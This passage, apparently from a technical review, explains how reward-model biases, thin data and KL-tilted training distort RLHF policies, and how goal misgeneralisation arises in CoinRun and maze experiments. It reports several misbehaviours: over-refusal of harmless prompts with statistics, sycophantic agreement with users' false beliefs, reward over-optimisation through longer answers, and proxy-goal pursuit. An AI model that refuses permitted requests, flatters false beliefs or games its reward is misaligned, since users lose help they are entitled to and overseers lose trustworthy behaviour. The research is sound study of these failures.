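Bharadwaj and colleagues compared an existing dataset with existing models, so they couldn't establish how much of a model's preference came from the imbalance in the data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues varied the data directly. They began with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every pair containing the format they wanted to test. They then added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer was labelled better than the same answer without the formatting. Finally, they tested each reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that format.

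| Planted pairs added | Bold version favoured | List version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough because the researchers had already deleted all the pairs in which a list or bold text could have lost, so no other pairs contradicted the planted ones. The two answers in each planted pair also had identical content, so only the format could explain the label. In ordinary data, formatted answers lose some comparisons and differ from the competing answers in other ways, so the same number of pairs should have a smaller effect.

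A reward model can favour a format that never appears in its preference data. In the first row, no training pair contained bold text, yet the model favoured it 57.5% of the time. This preference must come from the underlying language model or from related features in the remaining pairs.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried to remove format bias by deleting every pair with bold text or lists from a full dataset, which discarded 57% of it. The resulting reward model was nearly neutral about format, but its accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench test set fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. They had more success with a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one to absorb the effect of format. It favoured bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53% of the time, and its safety accuracy was 82.9%. This method works only for features that a program can count, such as bold words or list items,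 so it would be hard to apply to sycophancy.

### Adding pairs that break the correlation

Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired their reward models by training them further on new pairs. To make these, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, keeping the chosen answer as it was. Each new pair belongs in the bottom left cell of the two-by-two table, where an answer without the feature beats an answer with it. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for the structure and jargon features they also added some ordinary conversations.

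The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often they and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The effect varied greatly between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
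| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Disagreement on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and on sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. The reward models had not favoured either feature more often than people did, but the new pairs counted against both anyway. In the list example, 62 extra pairs in the bottom left cell would bring w to zero, and 200 would lower it to −0.72, a penalty for lists. Deciding how many pairs to add, or whether to add any, therefore requires measuring human preference.

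A reward model can receive several of these corrections at once. After training on a combined set of 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness, the models favoured jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human rate of 20.9%. They still favoured the longer version 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people.

Moya and colleagues instead use *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature. Each answer is equally likely to count as the winner. Adding 200 ties to the list example would put 100 more pairs in each of the two informative cells, and w would fall from 0.64 to 0.31. More ties would bring w closer to zero but never below it. Ties are therefore safer than one-sided pairs if a feature shouldn't matter at all, but they would not reproduce people's dislike of jargon, because that requires a negative weight.

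A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties whose answers it scores most unequally. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which irrelevant details, such as a building's age, were correlated with better hotels. They then tested it on data with that correlation reversed. The model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen for their unequal scores, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. The researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had built the task themselves. In ordinary preference data, someone would have to decide which details are irrelevant, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

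Correcting one bias can also leave others untouched or make them worse. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared a reward model called FsfairX with OffsetBias, a version that other researchers had trained further to remove several biases, but not biases about format. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar shift when they subtracted points for length while training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur in training without the length penalty. The reward model's scores for existing answers could not have revealed this problem, because it appeared only in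 the answers the chatbot learned to write. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone and had not moved to another feature.

### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal* is a safety problem with the same cause. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines it as the tendency of a safety-trained language model to reject harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question. The proxy feature here is a word in the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair share the prompt, so the word can't favour either one by itself. The system instead learns that refusing is good when the prompt contains words like "kill". To learn a narrower rule, it needs examples in which a harmless prompt contains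 such words and the helpful answer is preferred. These examples are scarce because safety data consist mainly of harmful prompts, and general chat data seldom use the same vocabulary.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic test of the problem. It used 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, including figures of speech, definitions and questions about video games, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that named a safe context, such as a game, even though it mostly recognised the context. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular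 words. Training wasn't the only cause, because Llama 2's full refusals fell to 14% without the system prompt.

Later measurements show that models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models on OR-Bench, a larger collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% and had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often a model complied with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 0.3% of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% and complied unsafely with 0.16%. A model therefore doesn't have to refuse many harmless prompts to keep its rate of harmful compliance low.

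Words for groups of people can also trigger refusals. In the same audit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas cite earlier research which found that toxicity classifiers associated identity terms with harmfulness because those terms were common in the toxic examples. The audit didn't examine the chatbots' training data, so it can't confirm that the same thing happened with the chatbots.

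Comparisons between different prompts can't fully separate the effect of a word from the effect of the topic. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model had refused and, keeping the request the same, replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, including recent ones from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Replacing a word that their method had identified as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points. Single words therefore cause some refusals, but most refusals remained after the replacement, so other parts of the prompt must matter too.

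Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced refusals back to the training examples. They took harmful training prompts and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about how to access the cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards initially refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After safety training only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, it refused every cleaned-up prompt.

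That result alone is weak evidence, since a model that has seen only refusals may refuse nearly everything. This model also refused 96% of loose paraphrases that dropped much of the original content. A second run included harmless examples with helpful answers, weighted four times as heavily as the harmful ones. The model then refused 71% of the cleaned-up prompts but only 45% of the loose paraphrases. Because refusals fell as the wording moved away from the training prompts, the model must have partly learned to refuse the harmless content in those prompts.

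Xue and colleagues then trained a model on such cleaned-up prompts, paired with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. With Alpaca, the model refused 99.9% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts and 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 59% and 1%, respectively, with the matched examples. Alpaca contained many helpful answers, but few to prompts that resembled the harmful ones.

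With the matched examples, the model still refused far more of the hardest OR-Bench prompts than the 17% it had refused before safety training. It was also less safe than with Alpaca. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, it failed to refuse 8.0% with the matched examples and 1.4% with Alpaca, compared with 86% before safety training. The loss of safety was larger when Xue and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Matched examples reduced refusals of the hardest OR-Bench prompts from 98% to 57%, but raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model failed to refuse from 8% to 25%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures may miss refusals worded differently.

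## How policy training magnifies verdicts learned from thin data

A lopsided mix of answers or an accidental correlation can distort a reward model no matter how much data it trains on. For rare behaviour types, chance adds to the distortion. Suppose people prefer answers with a certain behaviour 60% of the time, and the dataset has 20 pairs in which only one answer shows it. Even if every label accurately records what one person preferred, the behaviour has a 12.8% chance of losing more than half of the comparisons and an 11.7% chance of a tie. In about a quarter of such datasets, the labels give no evidence that people like the behaviour. With 2,000 comparisons, the chance of a loss or a tie is practically zero.

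The behaviour's score is just as uncertain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 12 wins in 20 give a score of 0.41. About 96% of samples contain between 8 and 16 wins, giving scores from −0.41 to 1.39.

A large dataset doesn't help if few of its pairs differ in the behaviour. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) makes this precise with a bound on a reward model's error, for scores that are weighted sums of known features. If a feature varies independently of the others, the bound on the error in its weight shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs that differ in that feature, so halving the bound takes four times as many such pairs. Latham and Moharrami also warn that coverage can be poor even if the policy that wrote the answers could have produced any possible answer, because some distinctions may still come up very rarely.

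### What fills the gaps

When a type of behaviour has few comparisons, its score depends partly on similar examples, because the reward model uses the same parameters to score different behaviours. If only 20 comparisons involve refusals of medical questions, the score for such refusals may largely reflect how people judged other refusals. The score also depends on associations between words and ideas that the reward model inherits from the pretrained language model it starts from.

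Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured how much of this starting point survives. They examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Their method has a reward model score every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

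The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by meaning. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, so it predates the preference training.

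Christian and colleagues then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings to see whether more preference data would remove the difference. In a run with about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after that many pairs. They also tested a Llama and a Gemma reward model from another research group and found a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. That group had added a term to the training objective to preserve the language model's original abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

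Ordinary preference data probably contain very few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the question is a good test of what a reward model does where coverage is thin. The results are less informative about common behaviours, such as refusing or adding a caveat. They also come from comparing models with each other rather than with people. Two reward models that agree after 100,000 pairs are less dependent on their starting points, but both could still differ from human opinion.

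### The KL penalty and the exponential tilt

Standard RLHF trains the policy to earn high scores but charges it for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt, training maximises

average score − β × average of log(π(A) / π₀(A))

Here π(A) is the probability of answer A under the policy being trained, π₀(A) is its probability under the starting policy, and both averages are over the answers the policy being trained gives. The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The whole second term is the *KL penalty*. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting policy.

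We can work out the best policy by considering small changes to it. If the policy is already the best possible, shifting a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A can't improve the objective, and neither can the reverse shift. The first shift gains s(A) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A)), where s is the score, and loses the same expression for B. The expression must therefore have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(A) gives

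π(A) = π₀(A) × exp(s(A)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is known as an *exponential tilt*, because training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The formula DPO uses to define an answer's score is the same equation solved for s, apart from a constant.

Suppose people prefer answers with some feature 65% of the time, and the reward model has learned this correctly. The feature is then worth 0.62 points. If the starting policy shows it in 20% of answers and the answers are otherwise equal, the odds of seeing it are 0.25 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by exp(0.62), or about 1.9, and the feature's share rises to 32%. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(6.2), or nearly 500, and the share rises to 99%, even though people prefer the feature only 65% of the time.

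The tilt depends only on the score, whether that score comes from 20 comparisons or 20,000. The table uses the earlier example of a behaviour that people prefer 60% of the time and that starts in 20% of answers. It shows how that share changes after different results in a sample of 20 comparisons.

| Wins in 20 comparisons | Score | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
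| 8 | −0.41 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 12 | 0.41 | 27% | 94% |
| 14 | 0.85 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 1.39 | 50% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, the policy almost never shows the behaviour after 8 wins and nearly always shows it after 12, a difference of four labels. These results are for a policy trained to completion. Developers often stop earlier, and the policy's shared parameters prevent it from adjusting each behaviour separately, so a real policy may not move as far.

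### Why training finds overestimated behaviour

A reward model's random errors can average out over its training data, where it scores some behaviours too high and others too low. But policy training selects for high scores, and a behaviour can score high because the reward model overestimates it, so the reward model's errors on the trained policy's answers skew towards overestimates.

For example, if people like ten behaviours equally well and each behaviour's score comes from 20 comparisons, the highest score will be about 0.7 points too high on average, by chance. Policy training with β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of that behaviour by roughly 1,000, relative to a behaviour with an accurate score. With 2,000 comparisons each, the highest score would be only about 0.07 points too high, and the odds would double.

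Researchers call the general problem *reward over-optimisation*. As training continues, the policy's scores keep rising while the quality of its answers rises more slowly or falls.

How much harm the errors can do depends on how far the policy's answers have moved from the reward model's training data. The usual measure of this distance is a *coverage coefficient*. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define it as

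C = √(average of (p/q)²)

where q is how common a combination of prompt and answer is in the reward model's training data, p is how common it is when the trained policy is in use, and the average is over the training data. If the two distributions match, C is 1. If the policy always shows a behaviour that makes up 1% of the training data, C is 10.

Tang and colleagues prove that

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × typical error on the training data

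where "typical error" means the square root of the average squared error. An invented case shows how a rare behaviour can reach this limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model scores everything correctly except one behaviour, which it overestimates by 0.5. That behaviour makes up 1% of its training data, so the typical error is only 0.05. Training then produces a policy that always shows the behaviour. The policy's average reward is now too high by 0.5, which is exactly 10 × 0.05.

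The full result is a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how far performance measured in training can be from performance on the true objective. It adds two terms, one for testing the policy on a limited number of prompts and answers, and one for *clipping*, a common technique that caps extreme values in the KL penalty. More test prompts reduce the first term but don't affect the term that contains C.

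The result is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller if overestimates and underestimates cancel. Developers can't calculate the typical error from preference labels, because it is measured against the true reward. If the policy gives answers that could not have occurred in the training data, C is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error.

The KL penalty limits C. When scores range from 0 to 1 and the reward model's data consist of the starting policy's answers to the same prompts, the tilt formula implies that C is at most exp(1/(2β)), which is about 1.6 with β = 1 and about 148 with β = 0.1.

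### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

Tang and colleagues also split the coefficient into two factors, one for a change in the prompts and one for a change in the policy's answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA report encountering both problems while training a family of reasoning models. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team trained the policy only on prompts from the reward model's own dataset of 82,000 pairs. They also removed mathematics prompts, because including them had lowered the policy's results on a mathematics competition by 2%.

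The policy's answers also moved away from the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the same data. With the smallest (7 billion parameters), the policy raised its reward scores largely by writing longer answers. It did much better on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges chatbot answers, when the results were not adjusted for style. With the largest reward model (72 billion parameters), answer length was much more stable.

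On RewardBench the two reward models were not far apart, at 92% and 95%, so a fixed test set revealed little of this difference.

Training with the small reward model also broke down sooner. With a light KL penalty, it stayed stable for 350 steps. Averaging the loss differently extended this to 550 steps, and limiting the reward to a range from −1 to 1 extended it to 950. With the large reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and the final models had no KL penalty. The penalty therefore matters less when the reward model's scores remain reliable for the answers the policy moves towards. Since Wang and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and kept the data the same, their comparison doesn't show how much the small model would have gained from better coverage.

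### How agreement with false beliefs grows

The tilt also magnifies preferences that the reward model has learned accurately. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a policy more sycophantic, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For one such prompt, let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. The tilt formula then gives

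change in p = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(s/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting policy almost always corrects the user, so a policy that is confident of the facts is largely protected, although a small enough β can still overcome this.

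When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly and favours whichever group, agreeing answers or corrections, has the higher average score. When β is small, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter most, so training can favour the other group instead. Suppose there is only one possible correction. Nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat it 60% of the time, while the rest are bad and beat it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers score 0.09 points less than the correction on average, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training makes agreement more common because it removes the bad answers and favours the tactful ones. If half of the answers agree at the start, 57% agree after training with β = 1 and 98% with β = 0.1.

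Shapira and colleagues then trace the average score difference back to the preference labels. As in the earlier example of lists, only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can create it. If a Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them in mixed pairs are positive. Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs without meeting this condition. In the example above, they win 54% but have the lower average score because the bad ones lose so heavily. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the result holds only when the bias in the labels is large compared with the model's errors on mixed pairs.

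This part of the theory assumes unlimited preference data, so amplification doesn't require thin coverage. With few mixed pairs, agreeing answers could also get the higher score by chance, even when people have no preference for them.

To measure how common such score differences are, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and this share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

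They also tested whether this difference predicts the effect of optimisation. They used *best-of-N* selection, which draws N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This can make an answer at most N times as likely as before, so N limits how far selection can shift the answers, as β does in training. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. A fully trained RLHF policy was also more sycophantic than its counterpart without RLHF.

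The best-of-N results support the claim that score differences determine the direction of the change. They don't show where those differences came from, since the researchers didn't examine the labels behind the reward models. Labellers may really have preferred agreement, or the reward models may have scored unfamiliar answers incorrectly. Corrections also scored higher for most prompts, so optimising against these reward models should often reduce sycophancy.

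Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers might favour agreement because an agreeing answer can seem kinder, or because the labeller shares the user's mistake. If the second reason is common, sycophancy should grow more when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, because they would then be judging corrections of their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture.

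### Preference collapse

Training can almost eliminate minority preferences even when the reward model represents everyone's preferences correctly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case *preference collapse*. In their simplest example, 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a policy that maximises the score without a KL penalty gives that answer every time.

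With a KL penalty, the result depends on β and on the starting policy. For two answers, the tilt formula becomes

odds after training = starting odds × (labellers' odds)^(1/β)

The trained policy reproduces the labellers' split if β is 1 and the starting policy gives both answers equally often. If labellers split 60–40 in favour of answer A and the starting policy gives A half the time, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% with β = 0.1. With the same split, if the starting policy gives A only 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 14% of the time with β = 1, so the answer most labellers prefer remains rare. If the starting policy never gives an answer, the trained policy won't either, for any β.

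A low β therefore exaggerates the majority's preference, and any bias in the starting policy carries over into the trained policy. Raising β reduces the exaggeration but strengthens the influence of the starting policy's bias. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove this influence.

Starting policies usually spread probability very unevenly across answers. For the language models Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and compared their probabilities. Very often, one answer had close to 100% of the pair's combined probability. The reward models' preferences between the same answers were far more balanced.

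However, the less likely opinion may not have disappeared. Xiao and colleagues suspect that much of the imbalance comes from length, since a text's probability falls with every additional word. A short answer and a long one can express the same view, and a view can be common even if each text expressing it is unlikely. To measure the collapse of opinions, one would have to group answers by the view they express and add up the probabilities in each group.

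Instead of the KL penalty, Xiao and colleagues tried rewarding the policy for the variety of its answers. In theory, this makes the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, but OPT produced gibberish, because nearly all possible sequences of words are meaningless and the reward model had not learned to score them low enough. They then applied the variety reward only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting policy and kept a KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT.

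Whether a policy should reproduce the labellers' split depends on the question. If 60% of labellers recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a chatbot should give that answer far more than 60% of the time. But if 60% of users prefer one style of condolence, always using it would regularly disappoint the other 40%. The tilt formula treats the two cases alike because the reward model's scores are the same in both.

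## How rare training situations leave a wrong goal uncorrected

A policy can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it receives is correct. This can happen when a different goal, the *proxy goal*, requires the same behaviour as the intended goal in nearly all training situations. A policy that pursues the proxy goal then earns almost full reward. Training favours the intended goal only in *distinguishing situations*, where the two goals require different behaviour. If such situations are rare, the correction may be too weak. Proxy features cause errors in reward models in a similar way, but a policy can learn a proxy goal even without a reward model.

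If situations that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one are common in use, the policy skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In an ordinary failure of skill, by contrast, a policy does nothing sensible in an unfamiliar situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable policy can do more damage.

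### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on many computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. When the researchers later moved the coin to random places, the policy still dealt with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

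The training levels varied in layout, which taught the policy to handle new obstacles. But none of them separated "get the coin" from "go right", so both goals earned the same reward. The researchers then trained more policies with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, the smallest nonzero share they tested, made the policies much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped more.

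Small changes to every level can also be enough to correct the goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins at random within the rightmost 20% of each level. The policy learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. Small changes were less effective in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the policy kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

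If no training situation distinguishes two goals, the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a policy for reaching a yellow line. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, but when they then gave the policy a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. They expect policies to learn proxy goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or that offer more frequent rewards.

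In CoinRun, neither the policy nor the value estimate used in training had learned that the coin mattered. Across 950 game images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 trials. The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to predict reward at the wall.

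### Why training can accept the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about when rare distinguishing situations leave room for a wrong goal, which they call a proxy goal. They call each training situation a level, as in a game. In a *non-distinguishing level*, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training there can't correct the proxy goal. In a *distinguishing level*, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return more than some amount C below the best possible for the intended goal. The return is the total reward from a level, with later rewards counting slightly less, and the theorem assumes returns lie between 0 and 1.

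Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in use. Training has limited time and computing power, so it rarely finds the very best policy. The theory therefore assumes that it may end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. The theorem states that if

α ≤ ε

then there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average return in training
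- pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use
- falls more than β × C short of the best average return in use.

For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 2%. The best policy earns 1 in every level. A proxy policy earns 1 in the non-distinguishing levels and 0 in the distinguishing ones, so it averages 0.99. This is within 0.02 of the best, so training may accept it. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, the same policy averages only 0.10.

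A policy with the right goal can even score lower than the proxy policy in training. If it always heads for the coin but plays a little clumsily and earns 0.97 in every level, its training average is 0.02 lower than the proxy policy's. It would still earn 0.97 in use.

The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible under these conditions, but not that it will occur. Training may still find the right goal if that goal is easy to learn. Some mistakes also remain possible when the share of distinguishing levels, α, is above the tolerance, ε. If α is 5% and ε is 2%, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses 0.05 and is not acceptable. But a policy that pursues the proxy in two fifths of the distinguishing levels loses only 0.02, so training may still accept it.

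### How rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds, based on the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, to find out how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs. In each, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
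| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate. For instance, randomly placed cheese occasionally lands in the corner, or behind walls where no agent can reach it.

In Keys and Chests, collecting keys early is a sensible habit when keys are scarce. When they are plentiful, a policy with this habit makes long detours for keys it doesn't need. Langosco and colleagues saw this in their original version, where the policy detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest.

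The researchers varied α from 0.00001 (one distinguishing level in 100,000) to 0.1, and also trained policies on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, which drew levels at random from the chosen mix, the policies in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to correct the goal. Below these thresholds, the policies still did well in the usual training levels and earned a high return for the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones, so their low scores on the intended goal did not come from a lack of skill.

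The thresholds depend on the training setup, so developers can't assume they apply elsewhere. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the proxy easy to learn by including the dish's position six times in the policy's input and the cheese's position once. When they included the dish's position only once, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with few distinguishing levels.

A policy can learn the wrong goal even after training on many levels that distinguish it from the right one. In Cheese in the Corner, a training run took 200 million steps across 256 parallel games, each of which got a new maze every 128 steps. That is about 1.6 million mazes. With α at 1%, roughly 16,000 of them had randomly placed cheese, and the policy still learned to go to the corner.

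Longer training helps a little, as the theory predicts, because it reduces the tolerance. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, policies gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did worse than most of the repaired methods did in 200 million.

### Training where the policy falls furthest short

The repair that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested changes the mix of levels during training. It relies on *regret*, which for a single level is

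regret = best possible return − the policy's return

One part of the training program, the *adversary*, searches for levels where the policy has high regret, and another part trains the policy on them. The objective is called *minimax expected regret* because the policy is trained to minimise its average regret on whichever mix of levels makes that regret largest. Nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance, because a policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, and the adversary then selects more of those levels.

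In the earlier example, the proxy policy averaged 0.99 in training and the clumsy policy averaged 0.97. The proxy policy's regret is 1 in every distinguishing level, so an adversary can raise that policy's average regret to 1 by choosing only those levels. The clumsy policy's regret is 0.03 on any mix of levels. Minimax training therefore selects the clumsy policy, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally.

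Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best on every mix of levels. The adversary could have chosen the mix that occurs in use, so regret on that mix can't exceed the worst case. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can, in principle, act optimally in every one. The policy's regret in use is therefore at most ε. Conversely, a policy that comes within ε of the best on every mix must solve the minimax problem.

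If the adversary finds a mix of levels that is only close to the worst one, the guarantee weakens by the size of the gap. It also weakens if the policy can't observe everything about a level, because two levels might look identical but require different behaviour, and then no policy can have zero regret in both.

An adversary that selected levels only for low returns would not work, because it could choose levels in which no policy can score. In a Cheese in the Corner experiment with such an adversary, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of its stored levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the usual training levels. The resulting policies performed badly even in ordinary levels. Selecting for high regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an impossible level is zero, so the regret is also zero.

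### Results with rare distinguishing levels

A program can't search every level, so the researchers used two approximations. *Prioritised level replay* samples new levels from the training mix, estimates the policy's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096 levels. The policy trains on levels from the store. *ACCEL* also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited version if its estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but not turn an ordinary level into one.

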